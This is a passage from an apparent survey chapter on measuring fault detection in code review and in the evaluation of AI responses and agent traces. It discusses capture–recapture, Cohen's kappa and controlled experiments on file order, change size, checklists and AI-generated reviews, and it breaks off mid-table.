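Researchers have also begun to plant faults in agent traces. *Aegis* (2025) starts from successful runs by groups of agents and corrupts an agent's input or output, so the researchers know which agent failed and how. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tests whether AI auditors can use a research agent's trace to spot corrupted claims.

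It is less clear in a trace when a reviewer has found the fault. Suppose the agent buying museum tickets misreads the date at step 5 and reaches the payment at step 30. A reviewer who objects at step 30 has prevented the wrong purchase but may not know where the error came from. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the step people pick as decisive often comes after the one where the wrong belief first entered the plan. Experimenters therefore have to decide in advance whether picking the later step counts as finding the fault.

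### Comparing two independent reviewers

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and making a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake. Eick and colleagues applied this method, called capture–recapture, to software inspection in the early 1990s. It requires reviewers to search the same material separately, but nobody has to plant faults for them to find.

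Let N be the unknown number of faults. The first reviewer finds a of them, the second finds b, and c faults are on both lists. The first reviewer has found a/N of all the faults. If the reviewers work independently and every fault is equally easy to find, the first should also have found about the same share of the second reviewer's faults:

c / b ≈ a / N, and therefore N ≈ ab / c

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six of these are the same. The estimated total is then N ≈ 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about four remain. The detection rates give the same result. The reviewers found 60% and 50% of the estimated total, so neither should have found 40% × 50% = 20% of it, or four faults.

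The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same faults. Suppose the program also contains ten faults involving time zones, and neither reviewer knows anything about time zones. The values of a, b and c don't change, so the estimate is still 20. But the program has 30 faults, and 14 remain unfound instead of four.

The same thing happens in a milder form whenever some faults are obvious to both reviewers and others are hard for both. The obvious ones increase the overlap c, and a larger c lowers the estimate. If p₁ and p₂ are the reviewers' average detection rates, and cov is the covariance between their chances of finding each fault, then roughly:

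estimate ≈ N × p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + cov)

If two reviewers detect 60% and 50% of the faults and their detections have a covariance of 0.1, the estimate is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%, of the true number. If the reviewers specialise in different faults, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high.

When the two lists have nothing in common, the formula divides by zero. Porter and colleagues dropped the method partly because their inspectors often found completely different defects. Chapman's correction avoids the division by zero:

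N ≈ (a + 1)(b + 1) / (c + 1) − 1

*Context Engineering* (2026) applies the formula to a check of AI-written material in which one reviewer found no defects and the other found 12. The estimated total is 1 × 13 / 1 − 1 = 12, which only repeats the second reviewer's count. It doesn't show that no defects remain, because a reviewer who found nothing provides no information about what the other missed.

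Briand and colleagues tested capture–recapture on requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. Professionals at NASA, working separately, had inspected the documents. The researchers grouped the inspectors' defect lists to simulate teams of different sizes, then compared the estimated number of defects for each team with the true number. The estimates were generally too low, and with two or three inspectors no version of the method was accurate enough.

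For larger teams they recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows some faults to be harder to find than others. Many faults found by only one reviewer suggest that more are still hidden, so the simplest form of the estimator takes the number of different faults found and adds (k − 1)/k times the number that only one of the k reviewers found. If four reviewers find 16 different faults and eight of these are on only one list, the estimated total is 16 + ¾ × 8 = 22.

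*Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 2001) reported more favourable results for pairs. In its simulation, an estimator that lets the two inspectors differ in ability worked well as long as its assumptions held, and using it to decide when to repeat an inspection was better than never repeating one. Because some real defects are harder to find than others, it is safer to treat an estimate from two people as the minimum number of defects than as the likely number.

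Ordinary pairwise labels can't be used for capture–recapture, because "left" or "right" doesn't record which faults the annotator saw. Two annotators would have to separately list the errors in the same response, or the faulty steps in the same trace, and someone would have to decide which entries describe the same fault.

If the same AI model serves as both reviewers, with settings that make it repeat itself, then a = b = c and the formula estimates that no defects were missed. Using different models helps only partly. In Dong's study, 20 readings by models from three families still missed 57 of the 110 defective programs. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of the 57, the written task did not specify what the program should do, so some of these may be flaws in the test rather than defects that all the models overlooked.

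### Counting later fixes

Developers learn of some missed faults when a program crashes or a customer complains. If reviewers caught 30 faults and developers later fixed ten more, the detection rate seems to be 30 out of 40, or 75%. Any faults still undiscovered make the true rate lower. With 20 of those, it would be 50%. Porter and colleagues considered counting later repairs the most accurate method available to them, but the data would arrive only long after the project ended. They also expected difficulty distinguishing repairs of old faults from changes that customers had newly requested.

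Researchers commonly use SZZ to connect a bug fix with the review that missed the bug. The method is named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who introduced it in 2005. It identifies a bug fix, takes the lines that the fix changed or deleted, and searches the version history for the earlier change that last modified them. That change is suspected of introducing the bug.

SZZ can identify the wrong change as the source of a bug. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who renames a function but forgets to update the code that calls it. The fix changes the call, so SZZ identifies the change that added the call, even though the call was correct at the time. The paper cites a study of the Linux kernel in which the fix and the faulty change had no files in common in more than 13% of cases. SZZ may also identify unrelated changes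 when a fix contains unrelated edits.

Kondo and colleagues instead let Claude Code search the version history freely. On 79 fixes to Java programs, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the best earlier method, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and detection rate. Some of its apparent mistakes were errors or ambiguities in the answer key. After the researchers corrected these, its score rose to 0.94.

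*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses later fixes to test AI code reviewers. It traces 174 known defects back to the pull requests that introduced them and has AI systems review those pull requests. The best systems found about a third of the defects. Each pull request has only one known defect, so a system that reports a different real defect gets no credit for detection. The test also includes only defects that a language model classified as recognisable from the code. One commercial reviewer made comments that were useful 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known defects, so a team that judged it by how useful its comments were would have badly overrated it.

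Counting later fixes misses faults that nobody noticed, that people learned to live with, or that disappeared when someone deleted the code. Faults in recent changes have had less time to show up, and those in rarely used code may go unnoticed for years. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced fewer later bugs to agents' pull requests than to human ones, but the difference could reflect how people use and inspect the code as well as how many faults it has.

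A chatbot's answer usually has no record of later fixes, as code does, and someone who ruins a carpet by following its advice may never report it. The nearest equivalent is a later message in which the user corrects the chatbot. For agents, researchers could count restored files, reversed edits and refunds. These counts would miss errors that nobody has discovered yet, such as a leaked secret.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

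Measuring agreement requires only two verdicts on the same item. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), annotation teams often treat agreement as a proxy for the truth.

Some agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each kept their usual mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. If each chooses the left response half the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

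The correction matters most when one verdict is very common. Two people who each allow 97% of an agent's actions at random would agree 0.97² + 0.03² = 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators judged whether 400 user preferences were still valid. Both answered yes every time, so their agreement was 100%, but kappa was undefined because it came to zero divided by zero. Nobody could tell from these labels whether the annotators would have recognised an invalid preference.

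Low agreement is also hard to interpret. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) lists vague instructions, too little training and a subjective task as possible causes. For example, two annotators who prefer different writing styles may both be right.

Even a respectable kappa doesn't show that reviewers are correct. Suppose a reviewer notices the decisive error with probability p, and then always chooses the right response. A reviewer who misses it still chooses the right response with probability q, for other reasons. The verdict is then right with probability:

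p + (1 − p)q

In an invented example with p = q = 0.1, one reviewer in ten notices the bleach, and nine in ten of the others choose the longer, friendlier answer that contains it. A reviewer's verdict is then right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of the time. Yet two independent reviewers agree 0.19² + 0.81² = 69% of the time, nearly always on the wrong answer. If the bleach is equally often on the left and on the right, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.38, well above zero. Adding a third reviewer and taking the majority lowers accuracy to about 9%.

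Dong, Lin and Lee came across a real case of this kind. A video on cell division put DNA copying in the wrong phase. The AI judge caught the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, including one who commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

The same formula can recover the detection rate from pairwise choices if experimenters plant the error. They show one group the pair with the bleach and another group the same pair without it. The second group's choices give q, since people who overlook the bleach should choose as if it weren't there. If 10% of the second group and 46% of the first choose the plain answer, then p = (0.46 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.4. So 40% of the first group noticed the bleach, although more than half chose the answer that recommends it.

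## Experiments on the layout, order and size of code changes

Researchers can test a display by giving randomly chosen groups of reviewers the same code with planted defects and changing only how the code appears on the screen. If one group finds clearly more defects, the display is probably the reason. Software engineers have used variants of this method to study the layout of a diff, the order of the files, the size of a change and how the author divides it.

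### Split view or unified view

GitHub offers both views of a diff, but there is no good evidence that reviewers find more defects with one than with the other. *An Eye-Tracking Study on the Use of Split/Unified Code Change Views* (Alcocer, Cossio-Chavalier and colleagues, 2023) asked 12 people to look for bugs in two commits (saved sets of changes). All of them used both views while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They experienced less visual strain with the unified view, but no difference between the views was statistically significant. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

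An experiment with 12 people can miss a real advantage. Suppose 70% of reviewers find more bugs with the unified view and the other 30% find more with the split view. If the researchers only count how many participants did better with each view, the result is significant only when at least 10 of the 12 did better with the same one. That would happen in only about 25% of such experiments.

Alcocer and colleagues suggest that the lower effort lets reviewers analyze the code more thoroughly, which can help them find more bugs. That is plausible, but their data don't establish it.

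Three years earlier, Cossio Chavalier, Sandoval Alcocer and Bergel also found no significant difference when people used the two views to assess commits, in *Assessing textual source code comparison*. They concluded that both views support the task equally well, which is justified only if the experiment was big enough to detect any difference that would matter in practice.

*Spotting the Difference* (Lanna, 2009), a master's thesis, reported much larger effects. Sixteen participants compared versions of real programs, using either a conventional two-column tool or Lanna's own single-column tool. With the new tool they were 60% faster on average, their answers scored almost 80% better, and all of them preferred it. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the single column, because the new tool also marked individual words and symbols instead of whole lines, gave additions,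 deletions and modifications different colours, and hid replaced text until the reader asked for it. GitHub's unified view, by contrast, prints the old line above the new one. The participants also only had to compare versions, and someone can list every difference correctly without noticing that one of them is a bug.

### A defect in the first file or the last

The evidence that file order matters is better. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked developers to review a change to five Java files of similar length. They planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants. The files were unrelated, so nobody needed to read one to understand the other. The review tool listed files alphabetically, so the researchers renamed them to change their order. They didn't tell participants about the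 planted defects.

One defect was an unchecked corner case, a value at the edge of a rule. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount, but the code tested for levels greater than 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other defect was a missing `break` in a list of shipping rates by country. In Java, `break` makes the program stop after the matching entry. Without it, the program applied the British rate and then went on to the next entry, which doubled the price.

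| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 2.75 |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 1.44 |

The odds of finding a defect are the number of people who found it divided by the number who missed it. For the corner case, they were 34 / 22 = 1.55 in the first file and 18 / 32 = 0.56 in the last. The odds ratio, calculated before rounding, is 2.75, so moving the file from first to last lowered the odds by 64% (1 − 1 / 2.75). Chance alone would produce a difference this large in only about 1% of such experiments. A model that also accounts for experience, review time and interruptions gives almost the same reduction, 62%.

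The difference was smaller and not significant for the missing `break`. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that this defect takes less mental effort to find, because a reviewer can recognise it as a familiar pattern without understanding the code. One participant who found the defect always checks for `break` statements, having forgotten them before. A reviewer has to compare the documentation with the code to find the corner case.

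This explanation may be right, but the experiment was too small to show that position affects the two defects differently. Based on the counts in the table, the true odds ratio for the missing break could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 3.1, a range that includes the 2.75 of the corner case. Position also has a clear effect when the two defects are considered together. Of the 50 participants who found exactly one defect, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last.

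The last file was also visible on participants' screens for less time than the first, an average of 6.1 minutes compared with 8.6. The tool recorded only what was on the screen, so these times are a rough guide to how long people read.

After the review, the researchers revealed both defects and asked the participants whether position had affected their results. About 73% said no for the corner case and 76% for the missing break. Fregnan and colleagues see this as a mismatch between what developers believe influences them and what does. But many of those who said no may have been right about themselves. The detection rate for the corner case fell by 25 percentage points, as it would if position decided the outcome for a quarter of the participants and made no difference to the rest. Participants could not tell from their own review whether they were in that quarter.

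The result helps decide whether an unrelated part should come before or after a pair of related ones, which the ordering principles leave open. Other things being equal, the part most likely to contain a serious defect should come first. But some file always has to be last, so a better order can only put a less important file there. The size of the effect in other reviews is uncertain, because the experiment used one language, five unrelated files and two defects, and only 106 of the 372 people who opened it completed it and met the researchers' conditions. Left–right effects with AI responses need separate experiments, because an annotator chooses between two texts instead of working through a list.

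### How later papers misquote the 64%

Odds are easy to mistake for probabilities. In *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), Rahman, Codabux and Roy write in one place that developers were 64% less likely to detect defects in the last file, and in another that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected. They repeat the second claim in *Does Order Matter?* (2026).

The two versions contradict each other, because a probability that falls by 64% has to rise by about 178% to recover. The experiment supports neither version. The detection rate for the corner case was 61% in the first file and 36% in the last, so participants were 41% less likely to find it in the last file, or 69% more likely to find it in the first. The 69% is close to 64% only by coincidence, since the 64% measured something else.

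Both versions also apply the 64% figure to defects in general, although it comes from the corner-case defect alone. Across both defects, participants found 60 of 106 in the first file and 42 of 106 in the last, so they were about 43% more likely to find a defect in the first file than in the last.

### Comments on earlier and later files

Before the experiment, Fregnan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real reviews. They collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. People had left review comments on 26,685 of them. The researchers focused on pull requests with two to ten files and counted only the first comment in each discussion, because a single long discussion could otherwise make a file look carefully reviewed.

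Files that appeared later in a pull request got fewer comments. The correlation between position and number of comments was −0.20, where −1 would be a perfect decline. It was −0.15 when the researchers counted only comments on the code as first submitted. The pattern remained after they controlled for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test. Under their model, the last file in a five-file pull request has roughly a quarter lower odds of receiving any comment than the first.

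*Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and Kalina, 2023) found that files shown higher in the list also got more comments in an industrial project, the programming environment IntelliJ IDEA.

Comment counts can't establish the cause, because alphabetical order isn't random. A project's naming habits may put its more complicated files near the top. Reviewers may also comment on a problem once and expect the author to fix it in later files too, although Fregnan and colleagues found such comments in only eight of the 100 pull requests they checked by hand. The experiment avoids both problems, but only by making the first and last files equally worth reading. Some reviewers also don't follow the listed order. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of more than 23,000 pull requests in which 44.6% had comments that departed from alphabetical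 order.

### Small and large changes

Baum and colleagues tested the effect of change size with 50 people, 46 of them professional developers. Each participant reviewed three changes to a text editor, taking a median of 84 minutes in total. The first was always the small change that let users rearrange columns, with its two positions in the wrong order. Two large changes followed in random order.

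| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Defects (of which delocalised) | 3 (1) | 9 (2) | 10 (3) |
| Average review time | 8.5 minutes | 24 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Detection rate, all defects | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Detection rate, delocalised defects | 76% | 35% | 21% |
| Detection rate, local defects | 50% | 35% | 41% |

The last two rows follow from the averages Baum and colleagues report. They fit the prediction that larger changes reduce detection of delocalised defects more than detection of local ones. But the researchers planted different defects in each change, so part of the difference may come from how hard those defects were to find.

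For a fairer comparison, the researchers looked at one kind of mistake, passing two values to a method in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants (76%) found it. Large change A contained two mistakes of this kind. Of the 25 participants who reviewed that change straight after the small one, nine (36%) found the first and eight (32%) the second.

These 25 people reviewed both changes, so their results can be compared directly. Ten of them found the mistake in the small change but missed the first mistake in the large one, and nobody did the reverse. If size made no difference, the chance of all ten differing in this direction would be about 1 in 1,000, the same as getting heads on ten coin tosses in a row.

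Tiredness doesn't seem to explain much of the drop in the detection rate, though it could also contribute because the small change always came first. The 25 participants who reviewed large change A last, when they should have been most tired, found the two mistakes about as often, with ten and eight detections.

The detection rate may have been lower for the large changes because people read them faster, which is a simpler explanation than overloaded memory. Based on average times, reviewers read under four lines a minute in the small change, about nine in large change B and about 20 in large change A. Much of change A was code that had only moved, which may partly explain the high speed. Baum and colleagues accept that faster reading or lower motivation could account for the lower detection rate. Anyone applying the result should therefore consider how long reviewers spend on a large change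 as well as its size.

### Working memory and reading order

After the reviews, 45 of the participants took a working-memory test in which they had to remember letters while doing sums. Participants with higher scores tended to find more delocalised defects, with a correlation of 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1. There was practically no correlation between scores and finding local defects (−0.01).

This is what the working-memory account predicts, but the effect is modest. According to Baum and colleagues, a high working-memory score seems to be necessary but not sufficient for finding many delocalised defects. Review time was more strongly associated with the number found than the score was, and people who often reviewed code also tended to do better. The data showed no significant difference between people with low and high scores in how much worse they did when a change got bigger, although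 people with low scores should lose the most if large changes overload working memory.

The same experiment tested the ordering principles. Each participant read one of the two large changes in a better order, according to the theory, and the other in a worse order. In the most realistic comparison, which kept all the changes to a file together, 18 people found a median of 8.7 defects an hour with the better order and 5.5 with the worse one. The difference is large, but individual results varied so much that it was not statistically significant.

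Another 18 people reviewed code in a better and a worse order, both of which could mix parts of different files. The median was higher with the better order, at 9.4 defects an hour against 7.0, but the mean was higher with the worse one, at 9.8 against 9.4. The last 14 people reviewed code in two poor orders, one that kept files together and one that didn't, and did about equally well with both.

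Baum and colleagues draw no reliable conclusion about order. They had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, but they had only 50, in three separate groups. Twenty-six participants rated the change with the worse order as more complicated, and 13 rated the other change that way, but people don't necessarily find more defects in a change that feels simpler.

Many people also gave up. The researchers report that 23 of the 37 dropouts happened during a review with one of the poor orders, and 64 of the 100 completed large reviews also used one of those orders. Dropouts were therefore about as common under poor orders as one would expect if order made no difference.

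### Splitting one change into two

If reviewers find more in small changes, splitting large changes may help. di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* with 28 software developers and graduate students. Participants reviewed a change of about 100 lines to a small computer game. It gave one of the player's enemies new behaviour and also reorganised some code that all the enemies shared. Half of the participants received everything in one pull request, and the other half received two pull requests, one for each purpose. All of them had first programmed three small features for the game, so they knew the code better than people in most such experiments.

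| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Splitting the change did not help people find more defects. Each of the 14 people in a group could find three defects, which makes 42 chances per group. The detection rate was 48% with one pull request and 40% with two, and the difference was not significant. Of the measures in the table, only the number of false alarms differed significantly. Counting just defects and false alarms, precision was 20 / 26 = 77% with one pull request and 17 / 18 = 94% with two.

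In one false alarm, a reviewer said the program never used a variable that in fact controlled how often a loop ran. Such mistakes were rarer with two pull requests, and screen recordings suggest this was because those reviewers more often opened related files to see how the code fitted together. But the difference in false alarms rests on only seven cases, and the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the greater risk of a chance result. The difference in suggestions looks bigger, but it was not statistically significant, and a few people wrote many of the suggestions. The paper's conclusion still lists this difference as a benefit.

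This result is consistent with the one on size. Baum and colleagues compared a change of 31 lines with others at least seven times as long, whereas di Biase and colleagues divided the same amount of code, so their reviewers still had to read all of it. A team can't assume that splitting a 400-line change into ten pieces will produce the detection rate of a 40-line change. Splitting should make pull requests clearer and perhaps reduce mistaken objections, and the di Biase experiment found no increase in review time.

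### Reading the tests first

Programmers write test code to check that the production code, the part that users run, does what it should. Some reviewers read the tests first because the tests show what the change is meant to do. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) studied the effect of this habit in 154 reviews by 92 participants, mostly software developers. Some reviews opened with the tests and others with the production code, and participants could switch between the two with a button. The rest showed only the production code.

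The researchers had planted bugs and maintainability issues. Maintainability issues, such as a misleading name, make a program harder to understand or change but don't make it fail.

| Average share found | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in test code | 40% | 17% | Not shown |
| Bugs in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability issues in test code | 18% | 13% | Not shown |
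| Maintainability issues in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |

People who started with the tests found more than twice as large a share of the bugs in the tests, but less than half as large a share of the maintainability issues in the production code. Both differences were significant. They found about the same share of the bugs in the production code and took about as long, roughly seven minutes against six and a half. Neither of these differences was significant. Two experienced reviewers, who didn't know which comments came from which set-up, rated the comments as equally good.

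This trade-off resembles the position effect, because people found more faults in whatever came first and, for one kind of fault, fewer in what came second. Encouragingly, the effect did not extend to bugs in production code. Participants who saw only the production code found no more of those bugs than the others did, so reading the tests as well doesn't seem to have reduced the number found.

The figures for maintainability are less certain than those for bugs because the two changes contained only five maintainability issues across tests and production code, and results differed strongly between the changes. With other code changes, the loss might have been larger or smaller.

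Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what a faulty test would do. A test that passes whatever the program does can hide bugs for years, so it may be reasonable to accept a few more badly named variables in order to catch one. Starting with the tests helps little if they are poor or missing, and several developers whom Spadini and colleagues interviewed gave this as their reason for not doing so. In a separate survey of 103 developers, only 18% always or almost always started with the tests. Among those who didn't read tests first, 35% said they followed the tool's order, so whoever sets the default order also influences which faults reviewers find.

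### Rare faults and routine work

These experiments can identify causes that records of ordinary reviews can't. Fregnan and colleagues swapped the two files at random, which ruled out the possibility that the last file was just less interesting. But to get clear results from a few dozen people, researchers have to make defects far more common than they are at work. The small change in the text editor had three defects in 31 lines, and one participant said, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". Spadini and colleagues explain that with fewer defects they would have needed many more participants.

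The corner-case experiment gave 106 people one chance each to find the defect. If only one change in 50 contained such a defect, researchers would need about 5,300 reviews to get the same number of chances. The reviewers' behaviour might change too, since someone who has just seen 49 sound changes may read the next one less carefully than a volunteer who has just found two bugs. Baum and colleagues recommend studying whether the high density of defects in such experiments distorts their results.

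Unlike most reviewers, the participants also couldn't ask the author what a line was for, and most of them didn't know the program. But they had no deadline or queue of other reviews. di Biase and colleagues suspect that mixed changes may do more harm to people who have to assess many changes every day.

In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers' habits shifted within a single session. Participants spent an average of 30 minutes on the first large change and 21 on the second, and the average number of defects they found fell from 3.7 to 3.0. Because the experiment ended after an hour and a half, it can't show whether reviewers would keep that pace, speed up further or learn to slow down where it matters.

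## Experiments on checklists, earlier comments and automated hints

A team can get reviewers to slow down where it matters by telling them what to look for or where to look, through an instruction, a checklist, a colleague's comment or an automated warning. Reviewers may then catch more faults overall, or they may only shift their attention, catching more of the faults the help points to and correspondingly fewer of the others. Researchers can distinguish these effects only if their experiment includes faults that the help doesn't mention, and not every experiment does.

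### Asking reviewers to look for security faults

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java that registered new website users. The researchers had planted two security faults in the code. It copied a new user's data into an error log if it failed to save that user, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

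One group got no special instructions. The researchers told everyone else to look for security faults, and also gave some of them either a general or a tailored checklist. The general checklist had 22 items, some of them irrelevant to this code, while the tailored one had seven, all relevant.

| Instructions | People | Found the logged data | Found the MD5 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
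| Security request | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Security request and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Security request and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

The request alone raised the detection rate by about 40 percentage points for each fault. Adding a checklist made almost no difference. The groups were small, so a checklist could still help or hurt by up to about 20 points, but its effect is very unlikely to be as large as the request's.

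With the request, 84 of 117 people (72%) found at least one of the faults, compared with 8 of 33 (24%) without it, so people who received the request were three times as likely to find one. Braz and colleagues write that it made people "eight times more likely" to detect a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds, as in the file-order experiment.

A checklist can remind people to look at something, but they still have to recognise the fault. Several participants with a checklist missed the MD5 fault because they didn't know MD5 was unsafe, and one had considered it a good choice. Even so, 32 of the 76 people with a checklist said it had helped. Earlier experiments, many of them with students, had mixed results. In some, people with checklists found more faults or raised fewer false alarms, and in others there was no significant difference.

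Asking reviewers to look for security problems clearly helps them find more of these, but it might also make them miss more faults of other kinds. The researchers couldn't measure this because they had tried to remove all other problems from the code, though it seems likely. One participant who wasn't asked to look for security problems missed the logged data while concentrating on "code structure/readability/architecture", and someone who switches to security presumably has less attention left for those.

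An annotator who is asked only "Which answer is better?" is in much the same position as the group without instructions. Asking whether either answer could damage the carpet would probably help annotators who know that bleach destroys wool but weren't thinking about it. It would help little if they didn't know that, unless they also had time to look it up.

### Comments from earlier reviewers

Code review tools usually show each comment to all other reviewers immediately, whereas reviewers of scientific papers normally write their first judgement without seeing anyone else's. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether a visible comment makes later reviewers overlook other bugs.

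Eighty-five developers each reviewed one of two Java changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of them of the same kind. About half the developers saw a comment that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers counted how many developers found the other similar bug and how many found the unrelated one.

In one change, the comment was about a program crash when a value is missing. Reviewers rarely check for this because they expect whoever calls the code to supply the value. In the other change, the comment was about a corner case, which reviewers normally look for.

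| Bug still to find | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing value, after a comment on a missing value | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Corner case, after a comment on a missing value | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Corner case, after a comment on a corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Missing value, after a comment on a corner case | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

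Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind people of bugs they would otherwise forget and don't distract them from other bugs. The experiment supports the claim about reminding much better than the claim about distraction. Across both changes, people who saw a comment found 27 of 43 unrelated bugs (63%), and people who saw none found 30 of 42 (71%). That gap could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a true drop of more than 25 percentage points.

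The developers weren't unusually resistant to suggestion. In a separate test, about 70% of them overestimated how common the letter T is compared with other letters after the researchers flashed words containing it on the screen.

Seeing an earlier approval may lead reviewers to stop looking for bugs, whereas a comment about a bug gives them something to look for. The experiment didn't test visible approvals. Spadini and colleagues cite Thongtanunam and Hassan's study of tens of thousands of patches, which found a link between how often reviewers voted the same way as earlier reviewers and how prone a patch was to defects. Other factors had stronger links, and records like these can't show whether reviewers copied the earlier votes or reached the same view independently.

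In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a scientific paper based on the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With four people and one paper, the difference may be chance, and people who work from one critique can be expected to give similar ratings. Nothing suggests that the similar ratings were more accurate. Annotators who see each other's choices could also agree more without noticing more faults, so it is safer to collect their labels separately.

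### One, two or four reviewers

A team can add reviewers instead of directing one reviewer's attention. In the inspections at Lucent, Porter and colleagues randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each piece of code. The pieces averaged about 300 lines, and some went to two separate teams.

Single reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines than pairs did, but teams of four found no more than pairs. Two teams of two did no better than one team of four, and two people reviewing separately did no better than a pair reviewing together.

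Teams of four reviewers found no more defects than teams of two, which is odd. Members of the larger teams each found as many defects while preparing as members of the smaller teams did, and in the typical inspection no two people found the same defect, so four people should have brought about twice as many to the meeting. Porter and colleagues suggest that the larger meetings rejected too many of the reported problems. Teams of four did dismiss a larger share of them, possibly including real defects.

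Chance is another possible explanation. Only 13 inspections used one team of four and 26 used one team of two, and each covered different code with an unknown number of defects. Only seven used a single reviewer, and the researchers stopped using single reviewers early because they did badly, which can exaggerate a difference. A second reviewer probably adds findings, but the experiment doesn't show that a third and fourth add none.

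The value of extra labels on AI responses depends on the method used to combine them. Suppose the friendlier of two answers recommends bleach, each annotator independently has a 30% chance of noticing the bleach, and everyone who misses it prefers that answer.

| Number of annotators | Chance that at least one notices | Chance that a majority notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 22% |
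| 5 | 83% | 16% |

If annotators only vote, adding more of them makes the response with the bleach more likely to win, but if each lists the faults they see and someone checks the combined list, adding more makes it more likely that someone will report the bleach. A meeting that dismisses any fault only one person saw has the same weakness as a majority vote.

However, combined lists take work to check. At Lucent, only 13% of the problems that individual reviewers noted during preparation were defects that affected how the program worked. About half were false alarms, and most of the rest concerned style.

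### Risk scores based on past bugs

Some tools warn reviewers that a change is risky without pointing to a fault. Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024) built one called Gherald, which they describe in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*. It shows how much experience the change's author has with the project, and how often developers have recently changed or repaired the files and methods involved. The researchers had first tried an existing program that predicts which changes contain bugs, but only 49% of its warnings were right in one project and 30% in another.

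Each participant ranked three changes to a Java library by risk and then reviewed them. The 26 people who used the Gherald tool found an average of 30% of the known defects, and the 22 people without it found 12%. Half of the Gherald group found at least one known defect, compared with 23% of the other group. The Gherald group also found more defects per hour (1.38 compared with 0.71), but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

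The results are promising but fragile. Yu and colleagues had calculated that they needed 106 participants, but only 48 remained after they excluded people who hadn't reviewed properly. They also used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. On that test, the difference in the share of defects found would arise by chance about 3% of the time. A two-sided test would give about 6%, which is above the usual 5% limit.

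A bigger problem is that the researchers counted only the known defects that people found, not the false alarms. People who see a risk score may become more suspicious and report more problems, real or not, which would raise both the detection rate and the number of false alarms. Every participant's set included a change with no known defect, so the researchers could have compared how often each group objected to it.

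### AI-written reviews as a starting point

Unlike a risk score, an AI-written review identifies the line and explains what is supposedly wrong. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested the effect of such reviews with 29 developers, who completed 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 issues in 12 programs. Most of the issues made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it work incorrectly.

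In a third of the reviews, the developers started without an existing review. In another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4. For the remaining third, the researchers wrote a review that named every planted issue, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers it was generated automatically. Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments they received and add their own.

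| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
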